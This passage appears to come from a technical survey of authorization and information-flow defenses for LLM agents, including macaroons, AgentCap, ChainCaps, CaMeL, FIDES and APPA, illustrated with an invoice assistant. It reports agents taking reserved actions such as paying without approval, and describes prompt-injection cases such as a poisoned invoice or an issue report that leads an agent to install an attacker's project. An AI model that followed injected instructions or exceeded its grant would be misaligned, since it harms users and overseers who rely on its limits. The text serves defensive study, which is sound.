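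1. The server picks a random identifier $m$ and computes the signature $\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, m)$. The pair $(m, \sigma_0)$ would be a token for all of its files.
2. The server wants to give the assistant less than that. It writes the restriction $c_1$, "folder = invoices", and computes $\sigma_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_0, c_1)$. The assistant receives $m$, $c_1$ and $\sigma_1$, but not $\sigma_0$.
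3. The assistant wants its helper only to read. It adds $c_2$, "operation = read", and computes $\sigma_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_1, c_2)$. The helper receives $m$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\sigma_2$, but not $\sigma_1$.
4. The helper sends its token to the server with a request. Starting from $K$, the server recomputes the whole chain of codes for the listed restrictions. If the last code matches $\sigma_2$, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

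Each signature is the key for the next one. The assistant could use $\sigma_1$ to add a restriction, and the helper can use $\sigma_2$ to add another, without either having to contact the server.

To remove "operation = read", the helper would need $\sigma_1$, the signature for the shorter list. It has only $\sigma_2$, which was computed with $\sigma_1$ as the secret key. If the helper deletes the restriction but keeps $\sigma_2$, or changes "read" to "write", the server computes a code that doesn't match $\sigma_2$ and rejects the token. This protection depends on the assistant leaving $\sigma_1$ out of the token it passes on.

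Adding a restriction can never widen the token, because the server requires all of them to hold. If $A_n$ is the set of requests that a token with $n$ restrictions allows, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cap \{\, r \mid r \text{ satisfies } c_{n+1} \,\} \subseteq A_n.$$

If the helper adds "operation = write" after "operation = read", it gets a token that allows nothing.

A restriction can also require fresh evidence from another service, for example that the clerk is still logged in. Birgisson and colleagues regard this as their main innovation. One use is to withdraw access, because the token stops working once the other service stops providing that evidence.

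By default, anyone who copies a macaroon can use it. The holder can reduce this risk by restricting, say, the network address or the time of use. Also, only a party with $K$ can verify the token, so if the company wants a separate gate to check macaroons too, it has to give the gate this key. The gate can then create tokens for every file. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, gives this as a reason to use public-key signatures instead.

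### AgentCap's signed chains

With a public-key signature, the signer has a private key and everyone else can check the signature with the matching public key. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use such signatures for agents. A policy engine signs a token for one action on one resource, valid for a particular agent and session. The token also has an expiry time $e$ and a budget $b$ of calls. An agent with a token can sign a narrower one for a helper. If $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource and $d$ the number of further handoffs allowed, and a prime marks the helper's values, the new token must satisfy

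$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

Before a call runs, a gateway follows the chain from the helper's token back to the original token. At each step it verifies the signature, compares the token's limits with its parent's, and checks whether the grant has been revoked. It then verifies the policy engine's signature on the original token. Because the gateway checks every grant in the chain, revoking the assistant's token also disables every token derived from it.

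The delegation rule is less flexible than a macaroon's because it keeps the action and the resource the same. The assistant couldn't narrow a token for the whole invoices folder to cover only October's invoices, as it could by adding a restriction to a macaroon. The budget condition compares each helper's budget only with its parent's, so on its own it would let an assistant lend its whole budget to two helpers at once.

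Suresh and Gao made nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap rejected all nine. These attempts are the paper's only direct evidence about delegation. Checking a chain of three handoffs took about 0.15 milliseconds, so the check adds little delay. On AgentDojo, AgentCap lowered the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o, but it also checks where a call's arguments came from, which is unrelated to delegation.

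Several authors have proposed similar tokens as an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets one online service act for a user at another. OAuth already lets a client exchange a token for a narrower one, but only by contacting the authorization server each time. In Niyikiza (2026), *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a token lists the permitted tools and argument values, and its holder can derive a narrower one offline, adding to a chain of tokens. Each token also specifies its holder's public key. To use the chain, an agent has to prove that it has the private key for the last token, so a thief who copies the chain can't use it.

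On the mailing list where Niyikiza announced the draft, a reader who signs as Neil (2026) pointed out that deriving a new token leaves the earlier ones valid. A helper receives the whole chain, and Neil asked what stops it from sending an earlier token back to another agent. The draft's proof of possession should stop the helper from using that token at a gate, because the helper lacks the private key. The protection is less clear for an agent that accepts tokens from other agents without asking for this proof.

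Niyikiza's draft has no formal standing as a standard so far. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another chain of key-bound tokens for the same purpose. Asor intends to merge his approach with Niyikiza's.

### Intersecting the rights of user and agent

A token chain bounds what a helper receives, but the reporting agent with access to the payroll file already has rights of its own. One remedy is to allow an agent only what both it and the user may do. Engineers at Red Hat, a software company, demonstrated this with a set of agents that read company documents. If $U$ is what the user may access and $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ are the rights of the agents in the chain, the last agent may access

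$$U \cap A_1 \cap \cdots \cap A_n.$$

In the demonstration, Bob has access to documents from Finance and Admin. He uses an agent that has access to documents from Finance and Engineering, so through it he can read only those from Finance. Of the five documents in the system, Bob can open three on his own and two through the agent. Another agent has access to every department's documents, but it can't show Bob the Human Resources guidelines because he has no right to see them. The system also refuses any request from an agent that isn't acting for a user.

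A common alternative is impersonation, in which the agent uses Bob's login token. The agent then gets all of Bob's rights, including access to Admin documents it doesn't need. The records also show only Bob's name, so nobody can tell which agent opened a document.

With the intersection, the reporting agent refuses the clerk's request for payroll totals. But an intersection can force callers to hold permissions they never use directly, as it did in Java. Suppose the invoice assistant records each payment in an audit log that clerks may not edit. Under a strict intersection, it can't write to the log on a clerk's behalf. The company would have to give clerks write access to the log or let a separate component write to it, much as the Tymshare compiler needed its own right to the statistics file.

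The intersection also requires the gate to know which user is asking. For example, the invoice assistant might work for two clerks, Anna, who may approve payments up to 1,000 euros, and Ben, who may approve up to 4,000. If the harness keeps both clerks' valid tokens in one session and uses whichever one works, Anna can get a payment of 3,000 euros through on Ben's authority. Neither token has changed, and the payment is within the 5,000 euros that the head of accounts granted the assistant, but Anna's effective limit has risen from 1,000 to 4,000 euros.

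Growth in authority is easy to overlook when anyone can hold a token. Birgisson and colleagues note that a program can gain authority just by collecting macaroons, which are tokens of this kind, and they consider this a convenience. AgentCap avoids the problem between sessions by tying every token to one session, so giving each clerk a separate session would protect Ben's limit. If both clerks write to the assistant in a shared chat, the harness has to record who asked for each payment. If it can't tell, it should apply the lower limit.

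### What the proofs about L3M cover

The induction is simple, but a real harness can grant rights in many ways, and each has to obey the rule. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, wrote a harness in Lean, which Cedar's developers also used for their proofs. The *L3M* proofs are about checks in the harness's own code, whereas Cedar's are about a model of the software that companies run.

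In L3M, a human writes the first grant. An agent that wants to start a helper requests a grant for it, and the harness refuses the whole request if any part exceeds the agent's own grant. CapScope would instead drop the excess and continue. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a helper's grant never exceeds its parent's when the helper starts, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

The bound for the whole tree turned out to be harder. They proved that the obvious statement, that every helper stays within the first agent's recorded grant, is false after a single handoff. In L3M each agent automatically controls its own branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code repository. The recorded grant doesn't list them, but the agent can give a helper access to them. The correct bound adds these automatic rights. If $\mathrm{Own}(a_k)$ stands for the automatic rights of the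 agent $k$ handoffs from the start, it is in outline

$$G_n \subseteq G_0 \cup \mathrm{Own}(a_0) \cup \cdots \cup \mathrm{Own}(a_{n-1}).$$

The recorded grant described only part of what an agent could do, and the harness had not let authority grow by mistake. The reporting agent also violated the condition that the grant be complete.

A grant can also change after a helper has started. In L3M, an agent may give rights to a grandchild, and the harness compares these with the issuing agent's own rights. The grandchild can therefore have a right that its parent lacks, though the grandchild's rights stay within the bound for the whole tree. The theorem no longer applies if a human issues a new grant later.

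Budgets need a separate theorem, because helpers use them up. In L3M a budget is a number of model calls, and a parent lends part of its own to each helper. If the parent's limit is $p$, the helpers' limits are $b_1, \ldots, b_m$ and the parent has $p'$ left to use afterwards, then

$$b_1 + \cdots + b_m + p' \le p.$$

This stops the parent from lending the same calls twice. But Eisenach and colleagues proved it only for one round of loans. A proof for a whole run would have to account for later loans and repayments.

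The paper lists what its proofs take for granted, including the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, a few small C files and the programs that L3M starts, such as Git. Agents carry their rights as tokens inside the harness, and a check during the build, not a theorem, ensures that no code can forge one. The paper also has no theorem that the individual checks add up to a safe session, and gives an informal argument instead.

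### Restrictions that get lost on the way

A helper can stay within its grant and still do something the user asked it not to, if the grant is broader than the request. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens when nobody is attacking the system. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user wants some work done but reserves certain actions. In one task, the agents check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but they must not pay anything until the user approves, even though the payment tool is available throughout.

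The results depended strongly on how the agents were organized. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents that worked as equals and passed tasks among themselves did so in 0.7%. When supervisors divided the work among other agents, the rate was 11.7%, although these teams also completed more tasks (97.1%, compared with 86.1% for equals). Teams with one level of supervisors committed violations in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels did so in 19.8%.

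Xu and colleagues think the supervisors' summaries are responsible. A worker under a supervisor sees only a restatement of the user's request, which may not include the restriction. More than 70% of these losses happened at the first handoff. Deeper teams didn't lose the restriction more often, but they had more workers who could violate it. Since deeper teams also made more handoffs and tool calls, the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the increase.

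A better supervisor did not solve the problem. All-Sol teams, in which every agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, often lost the restriction, but their workers rarely took a reserved action (1.0% on average under supervisors). When Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%, compared with an average of about 9% for all-Nano teams. Companies have a financial reason to use mixed teams, with an expensive model planning and cheap ones carrying out the work.

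Xu and colleagues then tested two gates. For both, a separate model first turned the user's request into a policy listing which tools the agents may use now, which need approval and which are forbidden. One gate checked every call against this original policy. The other let each agent narrow the policy, but never widen it, before passing it to the next agent, and checked each call against the policy the calling agent had received.

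The narrowing policy follows the rule at the start of this section exactly, and no agent took a reserved action under it. But it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, and the share of completed tasks fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors couldn't foresee what the workers would need, so they withheld too much authority. Checking against the original policy lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 points overall. It reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, partly because the experiment automatically approved every call that the gate referred to a person.

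This seems to conflict with the CapScope results, where a single policy for the whole task let 33 of 75 attacks through and separate grants stopped nearly all of them without reducing the number of completed repairs. But the two experiments tested different things. Xu and colleagues' experiment had no attackers, so their original policy never had to protect a file from one agent while letting another edit it. CapScope had only one level of delegation, and when a coordinator left out a permission that a helper's role required, ordinary code added it.

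A harness can require each call to lie within both the user's original policy and the helper's own grant. The operator can then avoid much of the excessive narrowing by fixing the grants for routine roles in advance. For example, the helper that extracts amounts always needs only `read_file` on the invoices folder. If the operator sets this grant in advance, the assistant's model controls when the helper starts but not what it may do. A poisoned invoice could still make the helper report a false amount, which the assistant might then pay within its own limit.

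## Can calls that are each allowed add up to something forbidden?

Suppose the head of accounts widens the invoice assistant's grant so it can help with the monthly accounts. It may now read the payroll file, because clerks ask it about staff costs, and it may write to the outside accountant, who needs the invoice totals. A clerk asks it to send the accountant a summary of the month's spending. The assistant reads the payroll file and the invoices, writes a summary that includes everyone's salary, and mails it. A policy entry permits each call, so the gate allows them all. No agent has gained rights, but the accountant now knows the salaries, which the head of accounts never meant to share.

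In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "permission laundering". Restricted data reaches a forbidden sink through a series of calls that each pass their own check. An ordinary request can cause this, even without an attacker.

As with the prices copied into a bank transfer, every effect lies within $B$, so the condition $P \subseteq B$ can't prevent this. The disclosure depends on how the effects are connected. After reading both files, the assistant could mail the accountant only invoice totals in one run and salaries in another. Both runs have the same effects, so a gate that checks only effects has to treat them the same way. To block the second run by shrinking $B$, the head of accounts would have to remove either the salary file or the recipient, but the assistant needs both.

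A gate that searches each mail for salaries can miss a leak, because the model might round the figures or write that Anna earns twice as much as Ben. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, instead tracks where data came from. It attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data leaves.

### A budget for every value

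In ChainCaps, the label is a budget, meaning the set of sinks a value may still reach. A value is any piece of data that a tool returns or the model writes. Each entry in a budget combines an operation with a scope, such as sending mail to addresses at the accountant's firm. A budget that contains an entry also contains every narrower version of it.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools, so neither has to change. The operator writes a manifest for each tool. It specifies the initial budget of the data the tool brings in, the sinks the tool can use, and a limit on the budget of anything it produces. Let $\beta(x)$ be the budget of a value $x$. The proxy then follows three rules:

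1. Data from a source $o$, such as the payroll file, starts with the budget that the operator gave that source, $\beta(x) = \mathrm{Init}(o)$.
2. If a tool $t$ produces $y$ from the values $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, the result gets the intersection of their budgets and the tool's own limit:

$$\beta(y) = \mathrm{Pass}(t) \cap \beta(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap \beta(x_k).$$

3. A call that needs the sink $s$ runs only if $s$ is in the budget of every value that contributed to its arguments.

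The third rule is hard to apply when the model writes the arguments itself, because the proxy can't trace which parts of the model's input influenced them. ChainCaps therefore keeps a single budget for the whole context, equal to the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. Whatever the model writes inherits this budget.

The monthly summary would go through these steps:

| Value | How ChainCaps gets its budget | Budget |
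|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | set by the operator | {clerk, payroll folder} |
| Invoices | set by the operator | {clerk, colleagues, accountant} |
| Summary of both | {clerk, payroll folder} ∩ {clerk, colleagues, accountant} ∩ the summary tool's limit, {clerk, colleagues, accountant} | {clerk} |
| German translation of the summary | {clerk} ∩ the translation tool's limit, {clerk, colleagues, accountant} | {clerk} |

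The assistant can show the summary to the clerk but can't mail it to the accountant, because that sink is no longer in the budget. Translating the summary doesn't restore the sink. The assistant could send the accountant a summary of the invoices alone, as long as the model hasn't read the payroll file.

### Why the budget can't grow

Jiang and colleagues' non-amplification theorem covers every call that ChainCaps allows without declassification, which is a deliberate, recorded exception that lets restricted data reach a sink otherwise closed to it. If such a call needs the sink $s$, then

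$$s \in \mathrm{Init}(o)$$

for every source $o$ that contributed to its arguments. No chain of tools can open a sink that was closed to one of the sources.

The proof first shows that $\beta(x) \subseteq \mathrm{Init}(o)$ whenever $o$ contributed to $x$. This is true of data straight from a source, because the two sets are equal. Now suppose it is true of $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, and a tool combines them into $y$. Any source $o$ that contributed to $y$ did so through at least one of these inputs, say $x_i$. The budget of $y$ is an intersection that includes $\beta(x_i)$, so

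$$\beta(y) \subseteq \beta(x_i) \subseteq \mathrm{Init}(o).$$

The same reasoning applies to text the model writes, because the context budget is also an intersection. The proxy allows the call only if $s$ is in the budget of every value behind its arguments. Each source $o$ contributed to the call through one of these values, so $s$ must also be in $\mathrm{Init}(o)$.

This is much like the induction for chains of agents, except that the authority belongs to data. It has a similar weak point, because the proxy must track everything that contributed to a call. If a tool secretly reads a second file, or the manifest gives the payroll file too large a budget, the theorem doesn't protect the salaries. Jiang and colleagues also exclude information that passes through the model's hidden state.

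### ChainCaps on 82 tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 tasks that tried to move restricted data to a forbidden sink and 26 ordinary tasks. Each of five models attempted every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without:

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
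| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The attack tasks focus on this one kind of failure, so the first column doesn't measure how often it happens in offices.

ChainCaps blocked every attack in seven of the twelve categories. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly indirect injections, scripts that the agent wrote and ran later, and shell commands that moved data where the proxy couldn't see it.

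These results used carefully written manifests. In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues varied their quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests were too loose in some places and too strict in others, so they let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. Ten and three attacks out of eleven would produce the same percentages, so the sample may have been small. Still, the gap is large enough that who writes the manifests matters at least as much as the algorithm.

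If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps guesses from its name and description whether it is a sink, and denies the call if it might be. In one collection of tools, this method found every sink but also flagged many harmless tools.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to compare ChainCaps with two earlier approaches. On the recordings from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attack runs. A model of FIDES, an information-flow system from Microsoft, blocked 16.1%, and a model of PFI, which isolates individual tool functions, blocked 10.1%. These percentages aren't comparable with the live results, because in live runs the agent could refuse an attack or try another plan.

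Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit of the comparison. They applied simplified versions of the FIDES and PFI policies to the recordings instead of running either system. Their version of FIDES gave each value a single label for how sensitive it was. They argue that such labels are awkward when data may go to some sinks but not others, since distinguishing every subset of $m$ sinks takes $2^m$ labels but only $m$ yes-or-no entries in a budget. However, FIDES can also label data with a set of permitted readers and intersect these sets when it combines data. For mail to named people, that is almost the same rule as ChainCaps's, so the replay probably understates what FIDES can do.

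### Planning before reading

ChainCaps lets the agent's main model read everything and restricts where the results can go. Another approach keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses the actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted data.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they don't themselves grant access to anything. Before each tool call, the interpreter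 passes the arguments and their tags to a policy function, which allows or denies the call.

For the invoice assistant, the program might open an invoice, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and then call `pay_invoice`. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step that mails the payroll file, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, but a policy can use the tags to require that the account number come from the list of approved suppliers.

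*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the pattern can't handle tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. For example, if a clerk says "do whatever the auditor's letter asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the letter.

Later work also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose the program sets a variable `urgent` to false, and changes it to true only if the invoice contains the word "urgent". If the word is missing, the program doesn't change the variable, so it keeps its trusted tag even though the supplier determined its value by leaving the word out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that the interpreter can miss such dependencies and that the extension inherits the problem. An attacker can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes, for example by changing an invoice's due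 date, but can't add a new branch.

A small programming language with stricter labels can rule out some of these gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's tags in such a language and proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the program's label test classifies as trusted.

### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the model plan one step at a time. Each value has a label that says whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted, and data that combines two values is open only to people who may read both. Before each call, FIDES can apply two policies:

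- A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

If the model read every supplier's mail directly, its context would become untrusted after the first message, and FIDES would block all later payments. FIDES therefore stores such data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

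Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden data to choose the next step. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer a question such as "Does this mail contain an invoice?" and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text.

FIDES tracks data that moves from call to call, but not information that the agent reveals through its choices. If the assistant mails the accountant "all done" only when staff costs have risen, the accountant can learn something about payroll from a message with no payroll data in it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule that would prevent this, but judged it too restrictive. It would have barred an agent that had used a tool that could read secret data from then using any tool whose effects outsiders could see.

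In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent with no defense carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without its policy checks still allowed 21, because the planner could open untrusted variables and then continue as before. A manual review found no successful attacks on either agent when the checks were on.

The checks made the ordinary agent much less useful. On banking tasks, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES completed 52.5% under the same checks. Averaged over four areas, FIDES was 8 percentage points ahead of the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points ahead with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. FIDES did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o, at 41% against 73%, because the policies already allowed most of the calls there and the model often used the variables incorrectly. The tested version of FIDES left out the restricted answers.

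The three designs differ mainly in what they keep from the planning model:

| | ChainCaps | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a value's label records | sinks it may reach | its sources and permitted readers | whether it is trusted, and its permitted readers |
| When the model plans | step by step | before any model reads the data | step by step |
| What the planner sees | everything the tools return | only the user's request | trusted data, and names of variables that hold the rest |

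Tracking data doesn't replace checks on authority, because a payment that depends only on trusted data may still exceed the clerk's limit. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the path the data took with a check that the user's request authorizes the effect. In 62 of 79 sets of attacks, attacks succeeded less often against PACE than against the other defenses tested. But the full proof applies only to a stricter configuration than the one tested, because the tested configuration could restore a call that the path check had blocked.

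### Safe skills and unsafe pairs

Users often extend an agent by installing skills that other people have written, which can contain scripts as well as instructions. Registries usually check each skill separately, but an agent can use everything its skills provide together. If one skill reads files and another sends data over the network, neither can leak a file by itself. Let $\mathrm{Cap}(A)$ and $\mathrm{Cap}(B)$ be the powers that two skills provide, and $F$ a forbidden combination of powers. Both skills can pass a check for $F$ even though

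$$F \subseteq \mathrm{Cap}(A) \cup \mathrm{Cap}(B).$$

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often this happens among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They found 651 skills that individually contained none of ten forbidden combinations. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills as containing a forbidden combination together.

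Most of these flags were false alarms, often because the scanner reacted to a word in a skill's description. In an audit of 200 cases, people confirmed a real risk in a weighted average of 18.2% (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). If the same share applies to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs, or more than 8,000, are risky even though each skill passes the check on its own.

Installing a risky pair of skills doesn't make a model misuse them. Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials with real pairs of skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate test, six other models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Installed skills affect what an agent can do, but in these tests the request and the model mattered more for whether it complied.

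Outsiders can exploit such pairs without publishing a skill of their own. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one skill that reads public issue reports on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and another that installs and runs software projects. An attacker writes an issue report telling the agent to install the attacker's project. The agent reads the report with the first skill and installs the project with the second. The paper reports 612 dangerous chains of this sort among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked as clean. On average, 79.2% of the attacks worked across nine combinations of agent software and model. A different scanner rated every skill safe in only 13.7% of the chains, so better checks on single skills might have flagged many of the others.

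### The three-way combination

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler rule for spotting dangerous combinations. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, because an attacker can put an instruction in the content to send the data out. The rule is to avoid giving one agent all three capabilities.

The invoice assistant now breaks this rule because it reads the payroll file and suppliers' mail and can write to the accountant. The head of accounts could fix this by giving payroll questions to a separate agent that never reads suppliers' mail. Applying the rule doesn't require manifests or tracking individual values, so it is a good first check on a new design.

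Wang and colleagues' scanner can detect from a skill's files whether the skill can read private data and send something out, but not whether untrusted text will reach the agent, because that depends on how people use it. An operator should probably assume that any agent that reads mail or web pages will encounter untrusted text.

The rule addresses attacks, so it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, the assistant sent out salaries without reading anything from an attacker. Costa and colleagues describe a similar limit in FIDES. If an operator requires actions to be trusted but doesn't check who may read the data, the system treats any disclosure as intentional unless untrusted data influenced it. For data as sensitive as salaries, the operator should check the recipients too.

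### What if every sink ends up closed?

Intersections can only shrink the context budget, which creates a practical problem. If the model reads the payroll file at nine, its budget no longer includes the accountant. When a clerk asks it at ten to send the accountant some invoice totals, ChainCaps blocks the call because the payroll file might have influenced the text. Nothing the model reads later can restore the accountant to the budget.

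Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for labels that consist of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. With $n$ possible readers and $k$ levels, a label can narrow at most $n + k - 1$ times, and after that it stays at its most restrictive. They also prove that reading more data cannot lift a refusal caused by the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also warns that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive, and presents the dual LLM pattern as one remedy because it keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

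The simplest remedy is to reset the context budget at the end of each task, which ChainCaps can do. In a set of difficult ordinary tasks, this lowered the share that it wrongly blocked from 45% to 20%. Both figures are much worse than one would expect from the 96–100% completion rate in the main test. A reset is safe only if the harness also clears what the model has read. If the salaries remain in the model's context or in a memory file, the new budget no longer protects them.

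Some tasks require sending out restricted data. For example, the accountant may need the total staff costs for a tax return. ChainCaps allows this through declassification with a signed token. The token works once, only for the request and data it was issued for, and the agent can't forge another. The non-amplification theorem doesn't cover such calls, so the protection depends on the judgment of whoever issues the token. As with Hydra's amplification templates, someone has to decide who may create exceptions.

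APPA handles exceptions in a similar way. When it refuses a call, it looks for permitted ways to proceed and reports them to the agent. One is to have an approver rule on that exact call. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the operator sets limits in advance on what each approver may allow. A ruling leaves the agent's label unchanged, so permission to send the accountant one total doesn't help the agent send anything else.

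APPA can also avoid narrowing the label. The agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted or confidential data, and the copy returns only an answer in a form fixed in advance, such as an invoice number or a choice from a list. The harness then discards what the copy has read. The copy starts with the original agent's label, since otherwise an agent that had read the payroll file could get a clean label by starting a copy.

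The fixed form limits how much information the copy can return, but doesn't ensure that the information is true. A malicious invoice could make the copy choose "urgent" when nothing is urgent. The operator has to decide whether to trust such answers. Discarding the copy also doesn't take back any mail it has sent.

APPA also covers tools that both read and send data, such as one that opens a file and mails it in a single call. A gate that checks only the agent's current label would allow this call even if the file is restricted, because the label doesn't change until the tool reads the file. APPA computes the label that would result from reading the file and checks the recipient against it.

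Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios with three models, for 200 runs per model. With each model, the agent completed 176 to 180 of the 200 runs, and none of the 600 attacks succeeded. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested ways forward lowered the completion rate to 35.0%, and removing the temporary copies lowered it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases, so these features mainly help the agent finish its work after a refusal.

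Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36–46% of the same scenarios and let 26–35% of attacks through. This doesn't show that FIDES is a weaker design, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both the scenarios and the FIDES policies, and those policies didn't include several rules that the scenarios tested, such as sending something exactly once. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark they didn't write, no attack against APPA succeeded in 720 runs. But with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of tasks, compared with 64.2% for APPA, and allowed attacks in 0.8% of runs.

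### What the gate itself discloses

A gate also receives data. It needs some information about the recipient to decide whether the assistant may send a mail, and operators usually want a permanent record of the decision. If the harness sends the gate the whole call and the gate logs it, the log will contain the text of the mail. This can happen even when the gate refuses the call, so a gate that stops the salaries from reaching the accountant may still copy them into a record that auditors and other outsiders can read.

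Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, point out that default-deny doesn't protect against this, because it controls which actions run, not which data the gate receives. In their design, each argument of a call is sent from the agent's environment to the gate unchanged, sent in a reduced form, such as the part of an email address after the @, or not sent at all. An argument that nobody has classified isn't sent, which applies default-deny to disclosure.

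The log also stores a hash of the complete arguments, which is a short code computed from them. An auditor who later obtains the original arguments can check them against the hash. The gate can't verify that the agent's software computed the hash correctly, because it never sees the original arguments.

In Oswal and Cadeddu's example policies, 11 of 19 arguments reach the gate unchanged and six reach it in reduced form. The other two, the subject line of an email and the memo on a payment, don't reach it at all. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line so that a policy can check it, every later subject line goes into the log. No policy has changed and the gate refuses nothing, so there is no sign that anything is wrong.

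To prevent this, the operator can set a limit in the agent's own environment on what the agent may ever send to the gate. Central settings can narrow the limit but never widen it, so the no-amplification rule also covers disclosure. The limit is off by default, because requiring every operator to configure it first would make it harder to add new kinds of action. Oswal and Cadeddu's system has run only in a few private pilots, so there is no evidence yet of how many operators would turn the limit on.

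## What can the rules do when the allowed tool is a shell?

Suppose the head of accounts gives the invoice assistant another tool, `run_command`, so it can reconcile bank statements with short Python scripts. The tool is a shell, which takes a line of text and starts the programs named in it. The operating system normally lets each of these programs do anything the user's account may do. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the rights apply to everything a program does, regardless of the request behind it.

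A single policy entry for `run_command` therefore lets the assistant read, change or delete any file the account can reach and contact any server. If one of those files contains the key for the company's bank account, a script can contact the bank directly and bypass the 5,000 euro limit on `pay_invoice`. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in OpenCode's Plan mode.

The head of accounts could limit the assistant to certain commands, but it is often hard to tell from a command's text what will happen when it runs.

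### A permitted test command

The guarantees of both rules depend on the assumption that $\mathrm{Eff}(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(c)$, meaning that a call does nothing beyond what it declares. A developer can check this for `pay_invoice` by reading the tool's code. But the effects of `python reconcile.py` depend on a file that the assistant may have written a minute ago. A gate could read the file too, but no method can determine for every program which files it will change, just as none can determine for every program whether it finishes.

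The problem also affects commands that look harmless. Bouras and colleagues give the example of `pytest`, the Python testing tool that CapScope's runner may use. The runner has no capability to write files, but this is what happens when it runs the tests:

1. The gate finds `pytest` among the runner's capabilities and allows the call.
2. The harness starts `pytest`, which has the rights of the user's account.
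3. `pytest` imports the test files and the project's modules, and importing a Python module runs code in it.
4. That code can write to any file the account can write to, including source files.

Nobody has to attack the project for this to matter, since a test that deletes its temporary files might delete the wrong folder.

A patcher that may only edit source files and a runner that may only run tests can also combine to run any program, because the runner executes whatever the patcher has written. Bouras and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the calls an agent may make, and rely on a sandbox around the process to contain the effects of permitted commands.

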